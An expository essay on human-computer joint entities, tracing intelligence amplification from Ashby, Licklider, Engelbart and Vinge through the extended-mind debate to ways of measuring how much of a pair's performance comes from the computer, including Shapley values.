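# Human-computer joint entities: when the computer supplies much of the intelligence, and what better hardware adds

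## The idea and its origins

A human-computer joint entity is a person and a computer that an observer treats as one system and judges by their combined performance. The idea that such a pair could be more intelligent than any unaided person dates from the 1950s. Vernor Vinge listed it among four routes to greater-than-human intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In some of these pairs, the computer supplies much of the intelligence, and computers keep getting faster while people change little.

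An engineer might choose the dimensions of a pump using a program that tries out designs and scores them. The engineer decides what counts as a good pump, tells the program which dimensions may vary, and reads the results. The engineer notices that the best-scoring design would be impossible to clean, so changes the criteria and starts another run. Each run takes twelve hours. On a machine a thousand times faster, the same engineer could run the same program in 43 seconds.

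It isn't clear what the pair has gained. It may get the same pump sooner. If the engineer lets the program run for the full twelve hours, it will try a thousand times as many designs, which may or may not include a noticeably better one. The engineer may also work differently, because an answer in under a minute makes it practical to test one hunch after another without losing track of the reasoning. In every case, the engineer still reads and judges results at the same speed as before.

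A faster computer supplies more compute, which is the amount of calculation available. Compute depends on how fast the processors are, how many there are, and how long they run. Whether more compute makes a person and computer together more intelligent is a question about intelligence amplification, which means raising a person's effective intelligence by technical means rather than building a machine that thinks alone.

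### Vinge's argument from hardware

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented the paper at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Its subject was the "Singularity", the point at which entities more intelligent than humans begin to drive technical progress and the old ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge saw four ways of getting there:

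1. Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. Interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent".
4. Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The engineer with the pump program is a very modest case of the interface route. The network route is a collective version of it, with many people and many machines. Vinge claimed that the computer-based routes all "depend in large part on improvements in computer hardware". Hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades, and from that trend he inferred that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In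 his 2003 annotations to a slightly different version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he kept the date range and noted that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly.

For a machine that thinks alone, Vinge took the power of the human brain as a rough threshold, but nobody knew how much computing power that was. He reported that at a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, most expected parity in ten to forty years, and a few suspected the computers fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion. That uncertainty matters much less for the interface route, because a working brain is already part of the system and more compute helps from the start.

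Vinge gave a similar reason for thinking intelligence amplification "a much easier road" than pure AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on a working intelligence ought to be easier than working out what that intelligence consists of and then building a machine that has all of it. He thought the process was well under way, often without its developers recognising it, and supposed that a Ph.D. with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. As biological precedents, he cited Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals and Lynn Margulis's case for mutualism as a driving force in evolution. He called this support conjectural, and it is. His main argument is better, but it concerns only the starting point. A pair that begins with a human mind also begins with that mind's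 reading speed, attention span and working memory, and the argument doesn't show how far the pair can get while those stay fixed.

Vinge also did not think speed alone would be enough. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality, and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach a human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. In the 2003 comments, he described what he had come to consider the strongest argument against the Singularity, that people may get the raw hardware and still fail to organise it. He expressed this as a half-joking law that the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware under it. If that held for the pump program, each thousandfold increase in machine speed would add the same fixed amount to what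 the program can do. Vinge (2005) repeated the law in a talk, as one way the Singularity might fail to happen. So the hardware claim is best read to mean that better hardware may be necessary for all the routes but not enough for any of them.

### What earlier authors gave to the person and to the machine

The phrase "intelligence amplifier" is much older than Vinge's paper and goes back to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who wanted machines that could solve social and economic problems too hard for any human. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that waiting for a sufficiently clever leader was hopeless, because intelligence tests find few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. He noted that the real gain in physical power came when engineers learned to control power that muscles did not supply, not from breeding stronger slaves, as the Romans could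 have tried. A modern workman could control a thousand horsepower with muscles that supply about a tenth of one. Ashby calculated that amplifying intellect by the same ratio would give the user an IQ of a million.

Ashby treated problem-solving as selection, so selection is what such a device would amplify. Producing candidate answers is easy. A child doodling symbols could write down a correct trigonometric identity, but would just as readily write down a false one, whereas a mathematician can throw out the false ones. Selection can also happen in two stages, with a small choice controlling a large one. In Ashby's example, somebody who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to telephone Green, which is a selection of one bit. A secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

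In the intelligence amplifier, the person makes the small choice by stating the conditions a solution must meet, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine makes the large choice by taking possibilities from a random source and testing each against the conditions until one passes. Ashby had a small working demonstration, the Homeostat, which consisted of four interconnected boxes with a needle each. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, it changed its own internal settings, drawing on about 300,000 random combinations, until they did. Ashby had supplied the combinations without knowing which would work. This was his answer to the objection that a machine can select only what its designer has already selected. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* makes the same point with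 chess. A program can be no better than its programmer if the programmer lists all the good moves, but it can be better if it computes more alternatives and learns from its failures.

Ashby knew that an economy is far more complex than four needles, and the obvious worry was that finding a solution would take too long. His reply applies directly to the engineer's faster computer. Suppose a problem has a thousand components, each of which can take a hundred values. Trying every combination means 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, which would take around 10¹⁹⁹³ years at one per second. A device that tests a million combinations every microsecond, a trillion times faster, would still take around 10¹⁹⁸¹ years, which Ashby called "practically no change at all". But if the solver can settle each component independently, it needs only 100 × 1,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second.

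By the same arithmetic, a thousandfold speed-up helps some searches far more than others. With a hundred values per component, it lets an exhaustive search handle only one and a half more components in the same time (since 100 to the power 1.5 is 1,000), while a search that can go component by component can handle a thousand times as many. How much faster hardware helps therefore depends heavily on the structure of the problem and on whether anyone has found that structure. Ashby expected that many real problems could be split into separately searchable components, at least partly, but he had no proof of this for the social and economic problems that interested him most.

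Once Ashby's machine is running, the person has little to do, because the process continues "automatically" so far as the designer is concerned. The design is therefore a borderline case of intelligence amplification, close to a machine that thinks alone. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted the person to stay involved throughout. His model, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The two organisms are unlike, but the tree cannot reproduce without the insect and the insect cannot feed without the tree. He distinguished this partnership from two existing kinds of system. In the "mechanically extended man", the person supplies all the initiative and the machinery only extends the arm or the eye. In a semi-automatic system, the designers have tried to automate everything, fallen short, and left people to do the rest.

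Licklider based his case for symbiosis partly on a small study of himself. In 1957 he tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious as soon as he had plotted them. To compare six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, he spent several hours calculating to make the data comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose what to work on largely by how much clerical labour it would take. He acknowledged that one man's rough diary can't support much of a generalisation. If the 85 per cent figure is right, though, a computer that did all the preparation instantly would have made the same work at most about seven times faster, because he would still have had to do the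 other 15 per cent himself. The figure doesn't include the gain from taking on problems he would otherwise have avoided.

Licklider's division of labour follows from the diary. People set the goals ("at least in the early years"), form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle unlikely situations that no program covers. Computers turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the routine work between decisions. They may also do some diagnosis and pattern recognition, in a secondary role. He expected the two contributions to blend so completely in many operations that nobody could separate them neatly.

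Licklider presented symbiosis as an interim stage, and was willing to concede that machines alone would do most of the thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant problem-solving by themselves before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis, which left fifteen to use it. He wrote that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", but he thought those years should be the most creative in human history. Vinge later offered the same kind of partnership as a way to get past human intelligence, whereas Licklider thought machines would probably overtake the partnership.

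Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated the computer as only one part of the whole system a person works with. His 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* described a person as already "augmented" by four things: artifacts, or physical objects for handling things and symbols; language, which includes the concepts a person thinks with; methodology, the procedures and strategies for approaching a problem; and the training that makes the rest usable. He called the complete system H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

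Engelbart divided everything such a system does into processes inside the person, processes inside the artifacts, and composite processes that combine the two. Somebody writing a short memo may plan and compose it in their head and need artifacts only to type and distribute it. Planning a long memo is also a composite process, because it happens partly on paper. Organising all these steps is a further process, which uses the methodology. Engelbart assumed that the key decision or action that solves a complex problem comes from the state of the human's mind at that moment. Most of what the system has done up to then serves to bring the mind into that state.

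Engelbart's group at first rejected the term "intelligence amplification" because they did not plan to improve anyone's brain. They later accepted it in a restricted sense. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, the published version of the model, explained that the term does not imply any increase in native human intelligence. The amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system, which shows more intelligence than the unaided person could. This is the clearest early statement that a joint entity can be more intelligent than its human member. It rests on Engelbart's view that intelligence comes from the organisation of many simple processes, in a brain as much as in a computer.

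The model also makes it harder to say what it means for the person to stay the same. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any passage the user swept it across. The direct effect is small, since it only saves retyping. But a writer who can assemble a draft from pieces of old ones can write down thoughts in any order, sort them later, follow more complicated trains of thought and keep working files that were previously too much trouble, so one improvement near the bottom changes the methods further up. He also tried the reverse by writing with a pencil fastened to a brick. The writing was slower and less precise, it had to be larger if he hurried, and copying the passage twice tired his arm. His suggestion that a civilisation of brick-pencil writers would have kept different records and reasoned less on paper is guesswork, but his method of holding the person's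 native abilities fixed and varying the equipment is the right one for the question about the pump. In the thousandfold-faster case, the engineer's habits will probably change even though the engineer's brain stays the same, and some of the gain may take years to appear because people have to learn new ways of working first.

### Three ways of joining a person and a computer

These authors had quite different physical arrangements in mind, and better hardware does different things in each.

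A person can use a computer as a tool by stating a problem, handing it over, and waiting for the answer. Licklider showed how badly this could go by imagining a commander who tries to direct a battle that way. The commander spends one day formulating the problem and the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then prints a twenty-foot sheet of paper that suggests a tactic worth simulating, but by then the battle is over. The process takes more than a week, and a computer a thousand times faster would shorten it by less than six minutes.

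In continuous exchange, the person and the computer each respond to what the other has just done, quickly enough that the person can think with the results as they arrive. Licklider's symbiosis and Engelbart's proposals for a personal computer are of this kind. Vinge suggested a similar project, which would give a person displays and controls for intuitively steering searches that programmers normally leave to the machine. In 1960, this kind of work needed cheaper computers more than faster ones, so that people could leave a machine idle while they thought. Licklider called the large computers of the day "too fast and too costly" for one person's real-time thinking, and proposed that many users share each machine. Symbiosis also required advances in memory, languages that suited people, and displays as convenient as a pencil and pad.

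A computer may also connect directly to the brain. Engelbart observed that people act on the world only through "limited motor channels" and learn about it only through limited senses. A brain-computer interface would bypass both by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it without using muscles or senses. Vinge counted such links among the projects for intelligence amplification. They change how information passes between the person and the machine, which may or may not improve how either one thinks.

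A computer's power and the closeness of its connection to a person can vary independently. Somebody can consult a very powerful computer once a week, and an implant can connect a brain to something as simple as a cursor. More compute can also turn consultation into something close to an exchange, as it did for the engineer when the wait for each run fell from twelve hours to 43 seconds.

Any such pair raises three questions. The first is why the engineer and the program count as a single entity, when most people would say that the engineer is using a tool. Engelbart simply took the complete system as his unit, and someone who doubts that choice would need to be given an argument for it. The second is whose intelligence produced the pump, given that the program tried nearly all the designs and the engineer saw that the best one could not be cleaned. The third is how the pair's performance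 grows as the hardware keeps improving and the engineer's brain does not.

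## When a person and a computer form one thinking system

Engelbart treated a person and their equipment as one system but did not argue that they are one. The best-known argument came 36 years later in *The Extended Mind*, where the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) claimed that thinking sometimes takes place partly outside the body, in the things a person thinks with. If they are right, the pump program may be part of the engineer's mind while the engineer is working with it.

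The argument suits some equipment much better than other equipment. Five cases cover most of the range, and the same engineer could have all of them:

- a notebook of dimensions that worked on earlier pumps
- a calculator that the engineer always carries
- a chat assistant, built on a large language model, that the engineer consults all day
- an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal by itself, which designs pumps overnight and leaves a report for the morning
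- an imaginary brain implant that does geometry on request

### The parity principle

Clark and Chalmers began with three ways of judging whether a shape will fit into a socket. One person rotates the shape in their imagination, another presses a button to rotate it on a screen, and a third, in the future, uses a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. Most people would say that the implant is helping to do the thinking. The button starts the same kind of computation, and the only obvious difference is that it happens outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers would not accept this as a reason to treat the computer differently, because whether the mind stops at the skull is the point in dispute.

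Players of the computer game Tetris can turn a falling shape in their heads or by pressing a button. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but only about 300 with the button, including the time it takes to select the button. They also found evidence that players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, before they try to place it.

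Clark and Chalmers drew their parity principle from such cases. When part of the world does something people would readily call thinking if it happened in a head, that part counts as part of the thinking. They pointed out that the person and the object affect each other, and that taking the object away lowers the person's competence much as removing part of the brain would. On this view, a Scrabble player who shuffles the tiles to find a word is thinking with the tiles, and writing extended people's minds long before computers did. Clark and Chalmers did not claim that consciousness spreads into the tiles, and they noted that plenty of thinking inside the brain is unconscious too.

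Adams and Aizawa (2010) open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a riddle, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" They attribute to Clark the answer "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." Inferring that an object is part of a mind because it is coupled to one is what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. Nerves are coupled to the muscles they control but are not part of those muscles, and Adams and Aizawa argue that a notebook's link to a mind doesn't make it part of the mind either.

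Adams and Aizawa judge the object by the nature of the process inside it. They propose that thinking must involve "non-derived content". A stop sign means "stop" only because people agreed that it should, and the digits on a calculator mean numbers for the same reason, so their content is derived. A thought about a tree is about a tree without any such agreement. Their criterion remains a proposal, and they admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

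Clark had answered an earlier version of the objection in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006). He gives the example of someone who works out a problem by imagining two overlapping circles, where the overlap stands for the members that two sets share. The overlap has that meaning only by convention, yet the person is plainly thinking. Adams and Aizawa respond that convention explains what circles on paper mean, but the mental image may get its meaning in some other way.

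The charge of fallacy works against anyone who argues from coupling alone, but the parity principle also depends on what the object does. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but they think it is still a good question when thinking spreads across a tightly coupled system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for the meaning of what it does. A calculator can't do that by itself, but an engineer and a calculator together perhaps can, if the engineer vouches for the result.

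Adams and Aizawa also argued on empirical grounds that devices process information on different principles from brains. Their evidence was that brains can process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and make it possible to drive a car, while DVD players, phones and personal computers could not. Computers now do all three, which weakens the argument, although the principles may well still differ. Some later defenders of the extended mind accept such differences. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains that these "second wave" theorists think a tool can extend someone's thinking by complementing the brain, without doing the same job as any part of it.

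The complementary version suits the pump program better than strict parity does. The program tries thousands of designs in a night. No one has ever done that in their head, so it's hard to say whether people would call it thinking if someone did.

### Otto's notebook

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that a calculation can take place partly outside the head from the claim that a belief can exist outside it. The first claim doesn't imply the second, which she regards as more contentious.

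Clark and Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside the body, using the example of an imaginary man called Otto. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, which is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. If an otherwise identical Otto had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead. The two Ottos would have different beliefs, although nothing inside their bodies differed.

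Clark and Chalmers think it takes "one step too many" to explain Otto's walk by saying he believes only that the address is in the notebook. Nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her own memory, and the notebook is as constant for Otto as memory is for her.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, contrasts extended cognition, in which the surroundings are part of the thinking system, with embedded cognition, in which a person does the thinking but relies heavily on the surroundings. Somebody in a room with one friend can find the friend by glancing around for anything that moves, without a detailed mental picture of the room. The room makes the problem easier, but it isn't part of whoever solves it. Something can also help to explain an event without being part of it. A historian can't fully understand the German invasion of Poland without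 the German economy of the 1920s, but the economy was not part of the invasion. Rupert argues that scientists should prefer the embedded account if it explains as much as the extended one, because it is less radical.

For Otto, the two accounts seem to differ in little more than how they describe him, but the choice between them matters more for the engineer. If a pump turns out badly, somebody will want to know whether the program gave a bad answer or the engineer misread a good one, and they can't learn that from an explanation that treats the engineer and the program as one. Clark and Chalmers's appeal to simplicity works best when the equipment rarely needs to be mentioned separately.

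### Availability, access and trust

Clark and Chalmers did not think every handy object qualifies. They picked out four features of Otto's notebook:

1. Otto rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

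They doubted that past acceptance was necessary, because people may pick up ordinary beliefs without noticing. They did not require constant contact or a fast link. A calculator that somebody always carries could be reliable enough, even though it could be left at home, because brains are also impaired at times, for instance during sleep or drunkenness. A woman whose brain had only a slow connection to her own memories would still believe what she remembered, as long as she could retrieve it without a struggle. By this standard, a brain implant doesn't qualify as part of the mind merely because its connection is faster than reading.

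Rupert showed that the conditions are too easy to meet if they don't require past acceptance. Anyone with a telephone can call directory assistance, and callers normally accept the number the operator gives them. They would therefore count as already believing the telephone number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd. Requiring past acceptance avoids this result, but it gives a special status to what happens inside the person, and the point of the thesis was to deny that status.

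The problem is much worse with a chat assistant, which is at least as easy to reach as directory assistance and will answer questions about almost anything. An engineer who trusted it completely would have an enormous number of beliefs that had never crossed the engineer's mind, including some that the assistant would make up when asked. Rupert makes the related point that a person can create a huge database with one keystroke without grasping anything in it. This applies to the overnight agent, which by morning may have written hundreds of files at the engineer's request that the engineer has never opened.

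Kim Sterelny objects that people are often right not to trust what lies outside their heads. Others can read a notebook, alter it or plant something in it, so a sensible owner stays on guard. Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, connects this objection to the requirement of automatic endorsement. Clark and Chalmers answered the simple version of the objection by arguing that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too, and that the mere possibility doesn't deprive her of her beliefs. Their reply deals with rare tampering, but not with a source that is wrong fairly often.

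*Minds: Extended or Scaffolded?* (Sterelny, 2010) offers a more general picture, in which people build tools and stores of information that act as scaffolding for intelligent action. Much of the most important scaffolding is collective, and each generation passes it on to the next. Otto's notebook is an extreme case because it is very reliable, tailored to one person and used by nobody else. Sterelny thinks the extended-mind picture is "not false" but less helpful than his own. A commercial chat assistant is a less extreme case than Otto's notebook, because it serves millions of people and is only partly tailored to any of them.

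### Clark on generative AI

Clark applied his view to current systems in a 2025 essay, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. He argued that humans by nature build thinking systems out of brains and other things, and that generative AI can in principle become part of these systems. He also thought users would need "extended cognitive hygiene", which *Doom Researching* (2026) describes as a set of critical habits for ensuring that delegated thinking improves people's own thinking instead of degrading it.

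It's hard to be critical of a computer's answers and also endorse them automatically. The engineer can do both with a calculator by testing it once and trusting it afterwards. One round of testing is not enough for a chat assistant, which may be excellent on one question and wrong on the next. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that uncritical acceptance is the main way human-AI teams fail, so a language model in the hands of a good user is "consulted, not extended".

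The paper instead uses the term "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019. An AI extender doesn't have to meet the endorsement condition. Unlike Otto's notebook, it can adapt to its user and has considerable abilities of its own. This creates risks that Otto didn't face, such as the user's own skill declining or somebody manipulating the user through the tool.

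*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a category called "midtended" cognition, which lies between creation that a person steers from within and creation that draws on outside processes. An engineer who starts a sentence in a specification and accepts the assistant's ending seems to be a fair example, because the engineer didn't exactly intend that ending but didn't simply look it up either.

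### When the computer runs the process

The conditions for an extended mind all describe the person's access to the equipment and trust in it. They barely cover the case where a computer does most of the cognitive work. Clark's later writing makes the person's role explicit by comparing people with spiders, since the human organism makes, selects or maintains whatever it thinks with, much as a spider spins its web.

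Smart (2018) argues in *Human-Extended Machine Cognition* that if a device can be part of a person's thinking, a person can also be part of a machine's. According to Smart, this happens when people and technology carry out a cognitive process together and the technology does most of the controlling and coordinating.

Smart's example is Galaxy Zoo, a website on which volunteers classify images of galaxies by shape. If the website's operators replaced the volunteers with image-recognition software, the machine would be doing the classifying, and Smart sees no reason to deny that this is a cognitive task. The task was the same when volunteers did it, so they were part of the machinery that carried it out. He relies on a parity principle for machines, and concedes that it may give no clear answer about processes too unlike anything in a brain.

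Smart regards control as the hardest of his criteria. He suggests that people credit a cognitive ability to whichever parts direct the flow of information, and perhaps also to those that do most of the processing. These can be different parts. The pump program does nearly all the processing, but the engineer decides what it should look for and when to stop, much as Ashby's workman directed a thousand horsepower. The overnight agent, by contrast, selects which designs to simulate and which results to pursue. If it sends the engineer a question about whether anyone could clean a certain seal, the engineer's answer becomes one step in a process that the agent controls.

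However, the engineer set the agent's goal and can cancel the job in the morning. The result of applying Smart's criterion therefore depends on the period considered, because the agent is in charge overnight but the engineer is in charge over the week.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, discuss the question of control using their own system, Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions using a database of 58 of Clark's publications. A separate app searches the database and passes the relevant extracts to the model. Otto decides when to open his notebook, whereas the model just receives what the app gives it. They call this the agency problem and conclude that the database probably does not extend the model, although they note that this is the lead author's view and that not all of them agree on how much the problem matters. Newer models can decide when to search,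 which would remove the difficulty. By the same reasoning, a chat assistant that only answers when asked is a poor candidate for the centre of a joint entity, and an agent that decides when to consult the engineer is a much better one.

A group can be an agent without having a centre. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is an agent in its own right if it forms something like beliefs and goals, keeps them reasonably consistent, and acts on them. Its views can differ from those of its members. Suppose a committee of three reviewers is assessing a pump, and each will approve it only if it is both strong and cheap. Ann thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is strong but expensive, and Cara thinks it is cheap but weak. If the committee votes on strength and cost separately, it will approve the pump by two votes to one on each question, even though Ben and Cara would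 both reject it.

A person and an AI agent can't decide by majority vote, but they can follow a procedure. For example, the agent might rank designs by efficiency while the engineer strikes out any that nobody could clean. They might end up with the agent's fourth choice, which the agent would not have picked and the engineer would never have found. Similarly, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins argued that the crew navigating a ship can, as a group, have mental states that no individual member has. Rupert doesn't rule this out, but he thinks that when we ask whether groups have minds, many of us "quite rightly, lose our bearings".

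Group agency has a large advantage over the extended mind for pairs in which the computer does most of the work. An engineer who checks the AI agent's results and throws some out violates the trust condition for an extended mind, but this is ordinary behaviour for a member of a group. Group agency requires both members to be agents, which excludes notebooks and calculators. Whether an AI agent has goals in the full sense is open to dispute, but it pursues a target through many steps and changes course when something fails, which may be enough to count as a member.

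### The five cases compared

| Case | Extended mind | Non-derived content | Embedded or scaffolded thinking | Person as part of the machine's thinking | Group agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Yes, if always at hand and trusted | No | Yes | No, it controls nothing | No, it has no goals |
| Calculator | Yes for calculation, if always at hand | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chat assistant | Only for a user who rarely checks it | Unclear | Yes | Rarely, since the user starts each exchange | Weak case |
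| Overnight agent | No, the engineer hasn't seen most of its work | Unclear | Poor fit, since it works without the person | Yes, while it decides when to involve the engineer | Yes, if the two have a settled way of deciding |
| Implant | Yes | Depends on how it works | Unclear, since it is inside the body | Only if it directs the person | Only if it has goals of its own |

The "unclear" entries for the chat assistant and the agent reflect a gap in the theory. Text on a screen has derived content, but a language model also has internal representations whose meanings nobody assigned by convention. Smart thinks that systems organised along more neural lines may be capable of non-derived content. He adds that a joint entity includes a human brain, so at least some of its representations have non-derived content. Adams and Aizawa never required that all of them have it. The joint entity may therefore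 pass their test, but that doesn't settle whether the computer's part of the work is thinking.

Critics of the extended mind disagree most about the implant. Rupert describes the thinking subject as an organism, and an implant is at least inside one. Adams and Aizawa judge by the kind of process, so an implant that manipulates symbols whose meaning is set by convention could fail their test even in the middle of the brain. What the implant connects to also matters. An engineer with a brain link to the overnight agent would read its report faster, but their relationship with the agent would otherwise be the same.

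### One mind, or one system to assess

The arguments above have not settled the metaphysical question of whether an engineer and an AI agent are one mind. The functional question of whether anyone can assess them as one system is much easier. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes two traditions. Extended-mind theorists ask when an outside resource is part of an individual's thinking, while researchers on distributed cognition study how people, objects and practices share the work of a task.

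To assess a pair, an observer has to specify who and what belongs to it, give it a task and choose a measure of success. The system could be the engineer, the program and one particular computer. The task could be to design, in a week, a pump that a technician can clean, and the measure could be the pump's efficiency. Rupert, Adams and Aizawa could all accept the result, whatever they think about where the engineer's mind ends.

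This standard is easy to meet, perhaps too easy. An observer could also assess the engineer together with the office coffee machine, which may well improve the engineer's work but takes no part in designing the pump. Rupert warned that loose rules for combining things would produce an unmanageable number of systems. A pair is worth treating as one system when its members exchange information about the task and tests of each one alone would not predict how well they do together.

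Most claims about joint entities need only the functional answer. A researcher can count the wins of a chess player working with a chess program, compare them with the program's wins alone, and measure how much a faster processor helps, all without knowing whether the player and the program share a mind. Nor is that knowledge needed to measure the computer's contribution or to estimate how much such pairs speed up technical progress.

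Vinge's claim about superhumanly intelligent users requires a stronger assumption than Engelbart's, because it attributes the pair's abilities to the person rather than to the whole system. Someone who rejects the extended mind can still accept Engelbart's version and describe the user as a person of ordinary intelligence inside a very capable system.

Questions of control are partly functional too, because a test can show whether the engineer can stop the agent. Questions of blame and harm look more metaphysical. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. But the seriousness of the interference may not depend on whether the person and the computer form one mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that anyone who disrupts an AI system that people reason with owes them a justification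 in proportion to what they lose, even if the system is only scaffolding for their thinking.

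## Measuring how much of the intelligence comes from the computer

Vinge supposed that a Ph.D. with a good workstation, even one without a network connection, could get top marks on any written intelligence test. In his view, whenever people get better at finding information or passing it on, this raises their intelligence, "in some sense", above its natural level.

Such a score would be hard to interpret. An unaided person who does well on vocabulary and number series tends to do well at many other things, which is why psychologists can learn a lot from a short test. Nobody has shown that this holds for a Ph.D. with a dictionary and a symbolic maths program. The pair might get full marks for vocabulary because the dictionary contains every word, but that would be little evidence of what else the pair can do. A better workstation also couldn't raise a score that was already full marks.

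The score measures joint performance, meaning how well the person and the computer do together. It doesn't show the computer's share, meaning how much of that performance to credit to the computer. Finding that share requires testing the two separately. A 1993 workstation on its own would score zero because it couldn't read the questions. Suppose the pair scores 100 out of 100 and the Ph.D. alone would score 80. Removing the workstation then lowers the score by 20 points, and removing the Ph.D. lowers it by 100. With numbers like these, Vinge's example is a poor one for showing that much of the intelligence comes from the computer.

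### Four measures

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why credit is so hard to divide. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, anyone can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to divide a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his environment.

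A person and a computer are sometimes like the two bricklayers, for instance when each checks half of a parts list. More often one mixes the mortar. The pump program's designs are no use without the engineer's idea of a good pump, and the engineer's idea doesn't pump any water. Licklider expected the two contributions to blend in this way. Where they do, the computer has no single true share for anyone to discover. But it still makes sense to ask what would happen if one member of the pair were missing, or better, or worse. Four measures do this:

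1. The loss from removing the computer is the pair's score minus the person's score alone.
2. The loss from removing the person is the pair's score minus the computer's score alone.
3. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is what a member adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the members could join.
4. The effect of quality is how far results vary when a better or worse person, or a better or worse computer, takes the same place.

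A pair shows augmentation if it does better than the person alone, so that removing the computer would lower performance. It shows complementarity if it also does better than the computer alone, so that removing either member would lower performance.

A pair has only two orders of joining. The computer either comes first and adds its own score, or comes second and adds whatever the pair gains over the person. If v stands for a score, P for the person and C for the computer, then

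computer's Shapley value = ½ [v(C) − v(nobody)] + ½ [v(P and C) − v(P)]

and the person's value follows in the same way. Larger groups need more work. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses the method to credit individual remarks in a conversation, and three remarks already have six possible orders.

*Explaining the "Why"* (2026) lists four properties that make the Shapley value attractive. The members' values add up to the whole score. A member who never adds anything gets nothing, and two members who always add the same amount get equal values. If a task's score is the sum of two scores, each member's value is the sum of their values for those two scores. No other way of dividing the credit has all four properties.

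### Two worked cases

Suppose a person scores 40 alone, a computer scores 70 alone, and the pair scores 85. In another case, the person scores 20 alone, the computer scores 0 alone, and the pair scores 80. In both cases, the score is 0 when neither is present.

| | Person 40, computer 70, pair 85 | Person 20, computer 0, pair 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing the computer | 45 | 60 |
| Loss from removing the person | 15 | 80 |
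| Computer's Shapley value | 57.5 | 30 |
| Person's Shapley value | 27.5 | 50 |

With the strong computer, the computer adds 70 if it joins first and 45 if it joins second, an average of 57.5. The person adds 40 if they join first and 15 if they join second, an average of 27.5. The computer contributes more than the person on every measure, but the size of the difference varies.

In the case where the computer can do nothing alone, removing it lowers the score from 80 points to 20, which suggests that the computer supplies three quarters of the performance. But its Shapley value is only 30 points, compared with 50 for the person.

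The measures disagree because they treat overlap and combination differently. The strong computer and its partner have separate scores that add up to 110, but they score only 85 together, so 25 points of their abilities overlap. Removing either one loses only what the other can't cover, so the two losses add up to only 60. With the helpless computer, 60 of the 80 points exist only when both members are present. Removing either one loses all 60, so the two losses count those points twice and add up to 140. The Shapley value splits the 60 equally because it follows the rule that members who add the same amount get the same credit. The equal split is not evidence of who did the work.

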